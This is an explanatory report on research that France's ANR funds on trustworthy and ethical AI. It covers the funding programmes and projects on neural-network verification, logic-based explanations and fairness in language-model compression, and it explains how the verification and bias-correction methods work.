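# Trustworthy and ethical AI research funded by France's Agence nationale de la recherche

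## How does the ANR fund AI research, and where do trust and ethics come in?

The Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), created in 2005, is the French public agency that funds research projects chosen by competition. It answers to the research ministry. Universities, public research bodies, companies and associations apply for grants lasting a few years, and panels of scientists rank the applications. The ANR has had a role in France's national AI strategy since the government adopted it in 2018. Some of the AI research it funds concerns what French policy documents call *IA de confiance*, or trustworthy AI, meaning AI that is transparent, robust, safe, fair and respectful of privacy. The programmes described below all have wider aims than trustworthy AI, so their rules largely determine how much research on it gets done.

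### Two channels of money

The first channel is the agency's own yearly work programme. Its main component is the generic call for projects (*appel à projets générique*, AAPG), which is open to every discipline and, according to ANR's *Work Programme 2027* (2026), rests on researchers' initiative and curiosity. The second channel is the government's large investment programmes in higher education and research, which the ANR has operated since 2010. These programmes now form part of France 2030, a €54 billion investment plan that the president announced in October 2021.

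In the generic call, the ANR makes the awards itself, based on its panels' rankings. For the state's programmes, it acts as an operator, and ministers and their advisers set the theme and budget before it issues a call. The Cour des comptes, France's public audit court, described the steps that follow in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The agency issues the call, convenes an international jury and proposes a list of winners to the prime minister. It then signs the contracts, pays the money and has independent experts review the results along the way.

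Between 2018 and 2024, the ANR funded more than 720 AI projects under its own work programme, for nearly €340 million (ANR, *L'IA en France*, 2025). That is roughly a hundred projects a year, at an average of about €470,000 each. Under France 2030, the agency counted 161 projects, programmes and actions wholly or partly about AI, and put state support for their AI work at €938 million, an average of about €5.8 million each.

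The France 2030 total is therefore nearly three times the other, but the two are not fully comparable. The €938 million includes older investment programmes since folded into France 2030, and the agency did not specify the period it covers. It also includes a good deal of funding for teaching. *Compétences et métiers d'avenir*, one of the larger lines in the AI strategy, pays for training courses and had an AI budget of €200 million.

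### How a proposal passes through the generic call

The 2027 edition is now under way, and its rules appear in ANR's *Appel à projets générique 2027* (2026). The agency divides science into 57 axes, 38 within a discipline and 19 across disciplines, each with its own evaluation panel. Applicants first choose an axis and one of five types of grant: one for young researchers, one for a single team, and three for collaborations (between laboratories, with a company, or with a foreign team). Projects run for two to five years.

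Applicants cannot change their choice of axis later, and panels judge whether the project fits the axis as part of the criterion on scientific quality and ambition. A proposal must earn the top mark on that criterion to pass either round.

In the first round, most applicants submit a pre-proposal of at most four pages, including the bibliography. The deadline for 2027 was 13 October 2026. Panel members read the pre-proposals individually, then meet to decide which should be developed into full proposals. Teams applying with a company only have to register, and go straight to the second round if they are eligible.

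The full proposal is due at the end of March 2027 and can be up to 20 pages long. At least two outside experts write assessments of it, and the applicants may correct any factual errors in them. The panel then debates each project and agrees on a ranked list, weighing scientific quality, the team and its resources, and the expected impact. The agency plans to publish the list of winners in July 2027, and their projects can start from October.

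Panels consist of working researchers from the relevant research communities. The mathematics panel for the 2026 call had 18 members over the two rounds, including a chair and a vice-chair (ANR, 2026). The ANR commits to keeping the panels' rankings unchanged, and funds projects in each axis as far as that axis's budget allows.

The share of proposals that the ANR funds has been a political question. Hcéres, the French body that evaluates research institutions, noted in its evaluation of the agency that the state had set a target of funding 25% of generic-call proposals in 2024 and 30% by 2027–2030.

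Trustworthy AI's share of the generic call depends on whether researchers propose work on it and how panel members rank their proposals. A proposal on explaining a model's decisions competes with proposals on computer vision or machine translation under the same criteria. The selection rules contain no quota or bonus for trust. If few French teams propose work on a given risk, the call has no way to make more of them do so.

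The state does steer the call by naming priorities. AI is one of nine for 2027, alongside such subjects as quantum technologies, mental health and the pollutants known as PFAS. The ANR says a priority is meant to support "an increased number of projects" on its theme. Projects under the AI priority must have AI as their main component and add to scientific knowledge of AI itself. Most fall in the axis for AI and data science, but some fall in others. A biology project that only applies an existing model would presumably not qualify. The definition does not mention trust, safety or ethics, so the priority increases the number of AI projects but leaves the mix of topics to applicants and panels.

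### Trust in the wording of axis E.02

Most AI proposals belong in axis E.02, "artificial intelligence and data science", whose panel bears the code CE23. The ANR lists five themes for it and describes them as indicative. Four cover technical fields:

- the handling of large volumes of data;
- machine learning, including its theory and the evaluation of data sets;
- the extraction and representation of knowledge;
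- AI for complex tasks such as vision, language and autonomous decision-making.

The fifth theme covers methods that apply across the other four and address the scientific problems of putting AI to use, "in particular in terms of trust and frugality" (official English translation). Frugality here means using less data, computing power and energy. The methods should ensure transparency, safety, trust, privacy, fairness, and explanation of models for learning, decision and reasoning.

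The list is somewhat circular, since it names trust as one of the means to trust, and the agency defines none of the terms. Each can cover several research programmes. "Safety", for instance, could mean proving that a collision-avoidance system never gives a wrong order, or keeping a chatbot from helping someone commit a poisoning. Researchers in either field could argue that their work fits the theme. That openness suits a call in which scientists choose the subject, but it also makes the theme a poor guide to what the agency has funded.

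For the 2026 edition, the ANR (2025) described the fifth theme in the same terms as in the earlier edition and directed neighbouring subjects to the same other axes. It revised the list of keywords that follows the themes but did not change the passage on trust.

Several kinds of work that might seem to belong under E.02 go elsewhere. The ANR directs projects that combine AI and the social sciences to axis H.15, which joins mathematics and computing with the humanities and social sciences. The team must include researchers from both sides, who must design the questions together, and the results should matter to both fields. The agency excludes projects that only draw on some software engineering or only study a technology's impact. A sociologist who wanted to record how a welfare office uses a scoring algorithm, with no computer scientist on the team, would have to apply under one of the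 social science axes.

Axis H.17 covers security, including global security, crisis management and cybersecurity. Its keywords include the cybersecurity and auditability of AI models, and cyberattacks that AI has made more effective. Its aims also include fighting disinformation. AI for health and AI for transport have their own axes. Axes other than E.02 also cover technical aspects of trust. Axis E.03, on software and networks, covers the verification and certification of programs, and axis E.05, on modelling and simulation, includes models that experts in a given trade can understand.

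Counting only the trustworthy AI projects in E.02 will therefore miss some, perhaps many. The split may also affect what applicants write. A team that wants to study discrimination in a hiring tool can present it as a machine learning problem to one panel or as a joint inquiry with lawyers to another, and each panel will judge how well the project fits its own axis.

Separately, every applicant accepts general obligations on ethics and scientific integrity, and from 2027 must also declare any use of AI in preparing the proposal. For axis E.04, on robotics and human-machine interaction, the agency also says that proposals must address any ethical questions the project raises, but it gives no such instruction for E.02.

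### Programmes with a theme set from above

Alongside the generic call, the government has used the ANR to deliberately build up AI research. The first wave of funding, in 2019, focused mostly on people. In April of that year an international jury selected four interdisciplinary institutes, known as 3IA, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur. Together they host 150 research chairs, which are funded positions for leading scientists and their teams. The call described in ANR's *Chaires de recherche et d'enseignement en intelligence artificielle* (2019) ran from 30 April to 1 July 2019 and aimed to attract and keep academics whom other countries were also trying to recruit. The Cour des comptes counted 43 additional chairs outside the institutes, set up in 2020, four of them with money from the defence innovation agency. Another call, ANR's *PhD contracts in Artificial Intelligence*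 (2019), was meant to help double the number of doctoral students trained in AI.

The Cour des comptes judged that this wave had given French AI research a structure it had lacked. It estimated that the state committed about €588 million to AI research in 2018–2022, including computing equipment, but warned that the accounts for the period were patchy. It also criticised the method, arguing that a succession of short-lived calls can scatter research and that the institutes, which only really got going in 2021, risked following plans that advances in the technology had made outdated.

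The second wave falls under France 2030. Its research programme, PEPR IA, has a budget of €73 million. Three national research bodies lead it: the atomic energy commission CEA, the research centre CNRS and the computing institute Inria. The programme's nine projects involve more than 50 teams and average about €8 million each, about seventeen times the average AI grant from the ANR's own work programme. They cover frugal and embedded AI, trustworthy and distributed AI, and the mathematical foundations of AI.

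Trust is a theme in its own right in this programme. According to the Cour des comptes, the planners, who began work at the end of 2021, included it to control the *risque d'emballement*, the risk of AI getting out of control, mainly through software. They chose frugal and embedded AI because CEA and French industry were already strong in those areas. Although they consulted scientists widely, they did not consider generative AI a priority at the time. The programme's idea of trust therefore took shape about a year before ChatGPT was released, and before most of the current debate on general-purpose models.

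The largest programme, IA Clusters, supports nine university centres for research and teaching. The government cut its budget from €450 million to €360 million and shortened the contracts from seven years to five. The four 3IA institutes are among the nine. The figures and specialities below come from the Cour des comptes, which drew them from ANR data.

| Cluster | Lead institution | Former 3IA | Specialities | France 2030 grant |
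|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIRIE-PSAI | Université Paris Sciences et Lettres | Yes | Health, society, digital humanities | €75M |
| MIAI | Université Grenoble Alpes | Yes | Systems, energy, industry | €70M |
| Hi! PARIS | Institut Polytechnique de Paris and HEC Paris | No | Economics, management, engineering | €70M |
| PostGenAI@Paris | Sorbonne Université | No | Law, society and ethics; biosciences and health | €35M |
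| ENACT | Universities of Lorraine and Strasbourg | No | Human-AI interaction, materials, health | €30M |
| DATAIA | Université Paris-Saclay | No | Physics, health | €20M |
| ANITI | Université de Toulouse | Yes | Aeronautics, transport | €20M |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur | Université Côte d'Azur | Yes | Health, observation and environment | €20M |
| SequoIA | Université de Rennes | No | Cybersecurity, environment | €20M |

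Only the Sorbonne cluster has ethics as a listed speciality, and none has trust. These labels are coarse because they mostly name fields of application, and a centre for aeronautics may well do more work on reliability than you would guess from its label. Still, most of the money went to clusters that describe themselves by the industries and sciences they serve.

Much of the money has yet to reach laboratories. By 30 June 2025, the state had committed all €360 million for the clusters and paid out €61 million. For PEPR IA, it had committed €61.5 million and paid out €25 million. The state made its first commitments to the clusters in November 2024, three years after the announcement, and the ANR was due to measure the clusters' first results in 2026.

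The smallest of these programmes is a series of calls on specific AI themes, known as TSIA. It belongs to the agency's own work programme, but the state chooses the themes after talks with representatives of the scientific community. ANR's *Thématiques Spécifiques en Intelligence Artificielle (TSIA)* (2024) offered €6 million, normally up to €600,000 per project, which would fund about ten projects at the maximum. It had a single round of selection. One theme was AI for future communication networks. The other was software engineering for AI, including MLOps, the practice of deploying, monitoring and retraining models in service. This second theme relates to trust because the agency wanted methods that make AI code more reliable and detect when incoming data has drifted from a model's training data, but it presented the aim as getting AI into industry. The 2025 theme was AI for scientific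 discovery.

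## What has been funded on explainability, robustness and certification?

SAIF (Safe AI through Formal Methods, ANR-23-PEIA-0006) is the project in PEPR IA, the national AI research programme, that deals most directly with proving AI systems safe. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that software meets a stated requirement. Engineers have used them on critical software for decades, and according to SAIF's project summary, a growing number of safety standards require them. They are harder to apply to machine learning because developers train a model on examples instead of writing out the rules it follows.

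Caterina Urban of Inria coordinates the project with Zakaria Chihani of CEA. It held its first meeting in November 2023. SAIF's *Safe AI through Formal Methods* (2023) lists seven teams. Three are Inria teams (ANTIQUE in Paris, SuMo in Rennes and TAU in Saclay), one is CEA-List's LSL, and three are university laboratories (LaBRI in Bordeaux, LIX at Institut Polytechnique de Paris and LMF at Paris-Saclay). Neither the summary nor the slides from that meeting include a grant figure, and the programme's average of about €8 million per project is only a rough guide.

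The project has three objectives:

- **Specifying.** Before anyone can prove that a pedestrian detector works, someone has to define a pedestrian. The slides put the problem as "what is a human in an image?"
- **Validating.** The teams want to verify larger models, more types of network and more kinds of property.
- **Guiding design.** They also want to build and train models in ways that make them easier to verify.

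### How a proof works, and why it gets expensive

A very small network illustrates the method. Its single input, x, can be any number between 0 and 1. Two neurons both compute ReLU(x), which is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Their results are h1 and h2, and the network's output is h1 − h2 + 0.5. The property to prove is that the output is always positive. This is true because the neurons are identical, so the output is always 0.5.

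Testing a thousand values of x would give 0.5 every time but leave infinitely many values untested. A verifier handles the whole range at once. The simplest technique, interval arithmetic, keeps only the lowest and highest value of each quantity:

1. h1 lies between 0 and 1, and so does h2.
2. h1 − h2 therefore lies between −1 (if h1 is 0 and h2 is 1) and 1.
3. The output lies between −0.5 and 1.5.

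The lower bound is negative, so the proof fails. The calculation allowed for an impossible case, in which one neuron returns 0 while its twin returns 1. The bounds are still correct, since 0.5 lies inside them, but they are too loose to be useful. Chihani's *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods* describes the general principle, known as abstract interpretation. The verifier computes an over-approximation of everything the model can do, and whatever holds for the over-approximation also holds for the model. A failed proof doesn't show whether the model has the property being checked.

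Better methods track how the neurons are related. They represent x as 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is an unknown between −1 and 1. Because x is never negative here, both neurons pass it on unchanged, so h1 and h2 both equal 0.5 + 0.5e. The subtraction cancels e, so the output is exactly 0.5 and the proof succeeds. A set of values described through shared unknowns in this way is called a zonotope. CEA's verifier, PyRAT, relies on several kinds of zonotopes.

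The difficulty comes from the bend in the ReLU function. If x can now range from −1 to 1, neither neuron is a straight line, so a standard zonotope method replaces each with the sloping band 0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25. Each neuron gets its own error term, and these errors do not cancel. The method can therefore show only that the output lies between 0 and 1, which narrowly fails to prove that it stays above zero. Splitting the problem at x = 0 solves this. Both neurons return 0 below that point and x above it, so the output is exactly 0.5 in each half.

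This strategy is called branch and bound. Two cases were enough here, but each additional neuron that might be on either side of its bend can double the number of cases, so twenty such neurons can produce about a million. Good verifiers usually avoid most of these cases, but in the worst case the number still grows exponentially.

### How far proofs reach today

Developers of verifiers compare their tools every year in the VNN-COMP competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that PyRAT came third of 13 tools. In the main track, PyRAT proved the property or found a counterexample for 2,679 of 3,373 problems, compared with 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. AI coding tools can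 evidently now produce verifiers that compete with ones specialists have developed over years.

Most of the networks in the competition are small. The image-classifying transformers have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, whereas large language models have billions. The benchmark's designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads because transformers are hard to verify. The resulting models classify only about 60% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. The task is to prove that changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 never alters the model's answer. Difficulty also depends on how much of the input can vary. One classifier in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems let only a single pixel vary.

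Transformers pose a particular problem because they use softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to one. If one weight rises, the others must fall. Interval arithmetic loses that relationship when one weight is subtracted from another, much as it did with the twin neurons. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) avoids the loss by using shared unknowns. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) derived the tightest bound possible from the score intervals alone, but they too tested it on models for small images. The SAIF project is also working on softmax, and Sasha Cuau of CEA presented a new way to approximate it at the project's April meeting, the SAIF Days 2026.

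Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee or verify a smaller part of the system. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) offer probabilistic bounds where a full proof would take too long. One VNN-COMP benchmark deals with language, including requests for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks a separate classifier with about 4,000 parameters, not the language model itself. At the SAIF meeting, Benedikt Bollig gave a talk on provable coordination between language-model agents, which concerns the messages the agents exchange.

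Specification is very important in SAIF because a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, for one network and one range of inputs. For example, a robustness proof for a road-sign classifier might show that faint noise cannot change its answer on a given photograph. That answer could still be wrong, and the proof would not cover snow on the sign or a different photograph.

Making networks provably robust also reduces their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The networks classified about 57% of test images correctly, and verification could certify the correct answer for only about 35%. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although PyRAT was not among them.

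### Explanations that guarantee a decision

The same techniques can produce explanations. Many popular tools score each input feature by its apparent influence on the output, but the scores come with no guarantee. A logic-based explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the values of the other features. Removing any feature from the set would break that guarantee.

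Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has "high income and (no debt or a guarantor)". One successful applicant has all three advantages. High income alone does not explain the approval, since someone with the same income, a debt and no guarantor would be refused. High income and no debt are together enough for approval, and so are high income and a guarantor. These two pairs are the smallest explanations of the decision. For an applicant refused because of low income, the low income alone is enough to explain the refusal.

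Checking an explanation means showing that no combination of values for the remaining features would change the decision. This is easy with three yes-or-no features, but with 100, two of them fixed, there are 2^98 combinations. Solvers do not have to list them all, but the problem remains hard in the worst case.

Louenas Bounia of the CNRS coordinates FORM-XAI, which aims to make such explanations practical. The ANR awarded it €335,115 for 48 months from September 2025. In *XAI for Black-Box Models Using Logic-Based Formal Methods and Combinatorial Optimization*, Bounia (2025) promises explanations "with mathematical guarantees" and names propositional logic among the methods. The summary does not define an explanation as a smallest sufficient set, but that is the usual meaning in this field and fits the methods.

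According to the summary, however, exact explanations require too much computation, so the project will look for approximations that balance rigour and speed, partly through statistical sampling. In the loan example, sampling might show that about three in four high-income applicants get approved, which is useful but weaker than a guarantee.

A related project, ERARE, received €665,029 for the same 48 months. *Explaining Robustness And deriving Robust Explanations* (Tabia, 2025) says the project aims to produce explanations that hold up when data are incomplete or imprecise, and to explain how uncertain or robust a model is. ERARE's industrial partner, KAPSDATA, makes software for managing energy use in data centres.

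One SAIF paper, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025), presents FaVeX, an algorithm that sorts the pixels of an image into three groups. FaVeX lets pixels vary by a set amount and calls a verifier to check whether the network's answer can change. A pixel is irrelevant if the verifier proves that the answer cannot change, and it matters if the verifier finds a change. If time runs out, the pixel is classed as unknown, whereas earlier methods counted such pixels as part of the explanation.

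FaVeX was up to 13 times faster than earlier algorithms on networks with 20 neurons, and up to 16 times faster on those with 100. On the largest network, which had 17 million parameters and 230,000 nonlinear neurons, it took an average of 74 minutes per handwritten digit, measured on only three images. Of the 784 pixels in a digit, it found about 207 that mattered, left 249 undecided and proved the rest irrelevant. The experiments covered only ReLU networks that classify images, and De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that even the largest is small compared with those in many real applications. SAIF shared the funding with ForML, an ANR project from the software panel, so some of the money for this trustworthy AI research came from outside the AI panel.

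Chihani's group at CEA studied explanations that seem convincing but do not hold. Some image classifiers come with explanations based on a resemblance to part of a training image. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) give the example of a bird that a network labels a royal penguin, with a score of 115 against 47 for emperor penguin. The explanation given is that it has a royal penguin's beak. They then describe a second image in which the beak matches equally well but the bird has more of an emperor's markings. The royal score stays at 115, the emperor score rises to 137, and the answer changes. The beak explanation was true of both images, so it could not have been the full reason for the first answer. Their method builds explanations with enough resemblances to guarantee the answer, without computationally demanding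 calls to a solver.

### Vehicles, counting and generative models

The ANR funded robustness research before SAIF began. In August 2020 it gave Stéphane Canu's team in Rouen €599,400 over 48 months for RAIMo, a research chair on AI in autonomous vehicles. According to the ANR's *A road toward safe artificial intelligence in mobility*, the team studied how to prove the quality of the decisions a vehicle's software makes. They turned safety requirements into optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can then establish whether a small disturbance could cause a bad output. The team also worked on monitoring the system on the road and making it more cautious when sensor data no longer resemble the training data.

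RAIMo produced a method for finding nearly invisible attacks that alter very little of an image, and a detector for unfamiliar objects. The team also tested its perception methods in mixed reality, which lets real vehicles replay dangerous situations safely. According to the original proposal, the optimisation problem "does not scale", and the later summary still lists a scalable solver as work to be done. The certification half of the project seems to have advanced less than the perception half.

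The ANR funds CyPhAI jointly with the Japanese agency JST. The project's researchers study how to model, test, verify, monitor and control physical systems in which AI plays a crucial part.

CRIL's *ANR JCJC CertAI* describes CertAI as "counting-based quality certification", with applications in computational biology. This presumably means counting how many possible inputs satisfy a property, whereas ordinary verification gives a yes or no answer. For example, under the bank's rule above, three of the eight possible types of applicant get a loan, and three of the four types with a high income do. Such figures can be informative when a strict guarantee is false or too hard to prove.

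Misbah Razzaq coordinates LOGIX, a project on logic-based explanation of neural networks. It is among the winners listed in ANR's *Appel à projets Thématiques Spécifiques en Intelligence Artificielle (TSIA)* (2025), which gives only titles and coordinators.

Of the projects here, PRODIGE-IA deals most directly with generative AI. According to LabHC's *PEPR PRODIGE-IA*, it studies how well generative models generalise beyond their training data, how to make them efficient and explainable, and how to generate structured objects such as graphs. The partners mention plagiarism and the amplification of bias as reasons for the work. They use pure mathematics and statistics, including random matrix theory and optimal transport. Any guarantees would probably concern how a type of model behaves in general, rather than certify one trained system.

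| Project | Funding route | Period | ANR grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIF | PEPR IA | From November 2023 | Not stated |
| RAIMo | AI chairs | 48 months from August 2020 | €599,400 |
| FORM-XAI | Generic call | 48 months from September 2025 | €335,115 |
| ERARE | Generic call | 48 months from September 2025 | €665,029 |
| CertAI | Generic call, young researchers | 2025–2029 | Not stated |
| CyPhAI | Joint funding with JST | Five and a half years | Not stated |
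| LOGIX | TSIA | Selected December 2025 | Not stated |
| PRODIGE-IA | France 2030 research programme | 2026–2030 | Not stated |

ANR's *Appel à projets générique 2026* (2026) lists further projects in this area. Etienne Boursier's SIGFM is on statistical guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. Marcel Steinmetz's TrustD3M is on trustworthy sequential decision-making, and Stephan Alaniz's VieLM is on interactive visual explanations for models that handle both images and text. The list gives no amounts, and funding depends on final administrative checks. Judging by their titles, SIGFM and VieLM deal with the kind of large model that verifiers cannot yet handle, but neither title mentions formal proof.

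### Confiance.ai, the industrial programme

The three published grants in the table total €1.6 million. Confiance.ai, a programme to help industry put trustworthy AI into critical systems, had a reported €45 million over four years. It was part of a state "Grand Challenge" on making AI-based systems secure, reliable and certifiable. *Confiance.ai*, a profile by the French AI news site ActuIA, dates the programme's launch to January 2021 and names the technological research institute SystemX as its leader. ActuIA has described the programme as a collective of 13 industrial and academic partners. It also had agreements with ANITI, the Toulouse AI institute that the ANR funds, to draw on the institute's fundamental research.

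The main output was a method for developing and deploying AI in critical systems, covering topics including robustness, explainability and reliability. Such a method can help a company gather evidence for certification, but a regulator or standards body still has to accept that evidence.

The €45 million came from the state. ActuIA attributes it to France 2030, but the programme started nine months before the president announced that plan, so the first funds presumably came from an earlier scheme. It is unclear whether the ANR had any role, because other public bodies also operate parts of France 2030. Without evidence of an ANR contract, the money should not count as ANR funding.

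Confiance.ai ended in September 2024. Its members decided to maintain the results, continue the research and promote industrial use across Europe. A European Trustworthy AI Association now offers methods and tools in this field. In June 2026 SystemX launched CSIA, a project that extends the Confiance.ai method to generative and hybrid AI. According to SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026), CSIA will work through about ten industrial use cases and design its tools to comply with rules such as the EU's AI Act and to complement those of the association.

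## What has been funded on fairness, ethics and AI in society?

Once researchers have chosen how to measure fairness, they can treat it as a technical problem, like robustness. Choosing a measure is difficult because reasonable ones can conflict.

### Two measures that disagree

Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 80 applicants are qualified, meaning they would repay the loan, and in group B, 60 are. Model 1 approves 60 people from A and 45 from B, all of them qualified.

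Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups. Model 1 fails this criterion because it approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B. It meets equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among qualified applicants, because it approves 75% of them in each group. Model 2 approves 15 more qualified people from group B, which makes the overall approval rates equal but the rates among qualified applicants unequal.

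| Model | Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved, of all applicants | 60 of 100 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 15 points |
| 1 | Approved, of the qualified | 60 of 80 (75%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | None |
| 2 | Approved, of all applicants | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | None |
| 2 | Approved, of the qualified | 60 of 80 (75%) | 60 of 60 (100%) | 25 points |

A bank that lends only to qualified people cannot meet both criteria here unless it approves nobody. Its approval rate for a group is the share of the group that is qualified multiplied by the share of those qualified people it approves, and the qualified share differs between the groups. The bank could meet both criteria by keeping Model 1's approvals and adding 15 unqualified people from group B, but those people would not repay. Who counts as qualified is also open to dispute, because banks judge this from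 past loans and have no repayment record for people they turned away.

Both criteria fit a general definition in *Fair-GPTQ* (Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin, 2025). A model is fair if a chosen measure of outcome differs between any two groups by less than a set tolerance. Choosing the measure and the tolerance is partly a legal and moral decision.

European law partly motivates this research. ANR's *Fairness Constraints and Guarantees for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the summary of the FaCTor project, warns that models making decisions about individuals could harm rights protected by the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Its team studies fairness together with privacy and usefulness. The FAR-SEE project studies face recognition. According to ANR's *Facial Analysis and Regulation* (2024), its researchers seek the best available trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and explainability,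 and hope to derive principles for regulating these systems.

### FAMOUS and data of several kinds

FAMOUS, coordinated by Cécile Capponi in Marseille, received €738,362 for 42 months from November 2023. It deals with multimodal data, which combine different kinds of information about the same case, such as a patient's brain scan and a doctor's notes. In *Fair Multimodal Learning*, Capponi (2023) treats each kind of information as a biased observation. Correcting them one at a time may not be enough. For example, deleting a patient's sex from the notes does little good if a model can infer it from the scan.

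The team plans to correct biases in the data across all the modalities together before training, then use some modalities to help remove bias from others during training. One of their tools is optimal transport, which finds the smallest total change that turns one distribution into another. If group A has test scores of 50, 60 and 70 and group B has 40, 50 and 60, a standard version pairs the scores in order and raises each of B's by ten. This makes the groups equal but also erases any real difference between them, so the choice of fairness criterion still matters.

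The partners include a neuroscience institute and the company Euranova, and some of the data come from biology and health. The project is due to run until spring 2027. Neither Capponi's summary nor *ANR FAMOUS*, a page from the partner laboratory LabHC, reports any findings.

The agency's slides for applicants, *AXE E.2 : Intelligence artificielle et science des données*, list ten examples of funded AI projects. Two of them, FAMOUS and REFAIR, are on fairness, and REFAIR focuses on data structured as graphs. Fairness's real share is probably lower than two in ten, since the agency chose the examples to show the range of the axis.

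### Bias in compressed language models

The DIKé project, *Bias, fairness and ethics of compressed NLP models* (Gravier, 2021), set out to study how shrinking a language model to save memory affects its biases, and to design compression methods that don't make them worse. The ANR awarded the project €566,364 for 48 months from December 2021. The partners were two university laboratories, in Saint-Étienne and Lyon, and Naver France.

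Fair-GPTQ, the method from the 2025 paper mentioned above, came out of this project. It is a form of quantization, which stores each of a model's weights less precisely. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The standard method, GPTQ, chooses rounded weights that keep each layer's outputs close to the originals. It doesn't specifically address bias, and earlier studies had found that quantization can make stereotyped answers more likely.

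Proskurina and her co-authors added a penalty for bias. They give the algorithm pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, such as "He is good at math" and "She is good at math". It then looks for weights that minimise the sum of three terms:

1. the squared change in the layer's output for one sentence;
2. the squared change in its output for the other;
3. the squared gap between the two new outputs, multiplied by a strength α.

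In a simplified case, a layer might output a single number, 1.0 for one sentence and 0.4 for the other, a gap of 0.6. With α set at 0.1, the sum is smallest when the outputs move to 0.95 and 0.45, reducing the gap to 0.5. If α were 0.5, they would move to 0.85 and 0.55. A real layer has less freedom because the same weights process every sentence, so correcting one pair affects all the others. After this correction, the algorithm rounds the weights column by column, adjusting those not yet rounded to offset each rounding error.

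The team used 4,212 sentence pairs and tested 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters. In one test, UnQover, the questions can't be answered from the context, so the right answer is "unknown". The table shows the percentage of right answers for four of the models.

| Model | Uncompressed | GPTQ | Fair-GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.6 | 33.3 | 58.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.1 | 14.0 | 26.7 |
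| Qwen-3-8B | 66.7 | 70.1 | 77.8 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 24.9 | 27.6 | 26.7 |

The gain for Mistral-7B-Instruct is large, and the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by less than two points. Fair-GPTQ reversed most of the decline in LLaMA but left it slightly worse than the uncompressed model, and it did not help the base version of Mistral. Ordinary GPTQ improved two of the four models, so compression does not always increase bias on this measure.

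A model that answered "unknown" to every UnQover question would get full marks, so the team also gave one older model, OPT-6.7B, questions with enough context to answer. Bias fell for nationality, gender and religion but rose for disability and race. Raising α helps only up to a point. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the UnQover score reached 75% at α = 0.25, then dropped to 40% at 0.5, and HellaSwag accuracy fell too. Fair-GPTQ looks like a useful correction, but engineers would need to tune and check it for each model and group.

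The DIKé researchers also examined how compression affects hate speech detectors and a model's confidence in its answers, according to Velcin's *Auditing and mitigating biases in (compressed) LMs*. In summer 2025 they organised a workshop in Marseille, whose proceedings are ATALA & ARIA's *Actes de l'atelier Ethic and Alignment of (Large) Language Models 2025 (EALM)* (2025).

Many fairness methods require data on each person's sensitive attributes, which datasets often leave out. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), including DIKé's coordinator, Christophe Gravier, address this problem in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*. They train a classifier to ignore information about such an attribute, and show that it can learn to do so from a different dataset in which the attribute is recorded.

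Most research on language-model bias has used English and North American stereotypes. InExtenso, coordinated by Karën Fort in Nancy, focuses on French. It received €581,601 for 48 months from September 2023, under an earlier edition of the themed AI calls. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic evaluation of biases in large language models*, Fort (2023) plans to trace bias from the model to two medical uses. One is helping to diagnose mental illness, and the other is extracting information from clinical records, for instance to find patients for drug trials. This design is sensible because a stereotype measured inside a model may have little effect on its medical output, while a small bias could exclude people from a trial.

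### Ethics as a subject of its own

These projects assume that engineers can measure and reduce bias. Ambre Davat, a researcher at Grenoble, questioned that assumption in a 2023 seminar titled "Biais : un concept technosolutionniste ?" Technosolutionism is the habit of treating social problems as if technology could fix them.

Davat belonged to the ethics and AI chair at MIAI, the Grenoble AI institute, which the ANR funded under grant ANR-19-P3IA-0003. The philosopher Thierry Ménissier led the chair from 2019 to 2024 and brought together about fifteen researchers from the humanities and social sciences. *Bilan scientifique chaire éthique-IA MIAI UGA 2019-2024* (Ménissier, 2025) sets out three principles behind their work: social scientists need technical knowledge of AI and cannot judge it from above; philosophers need other disciplines to evaluate it well; and researchers of different generations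 find new subjects by working together.

The chair's stated aim was to understand the psychological, social, moral and political stakes of AI, and to identify ethical rules compatible with democratic values. Its seminars covered:

- concepts such as explainability, fairness, accountability and transparency;
- AI and power, including surveillance and recruitment;
- health, including remote monitoring of patients;
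- law, including the EU's AI Act and whether an AI could have rights.

In March 2023, Jérémy Perret gave a seminar session on anticipating AI's impact beyond the immediate issues. The rest of the programme dealt mostly with technologies already or nearly in use.

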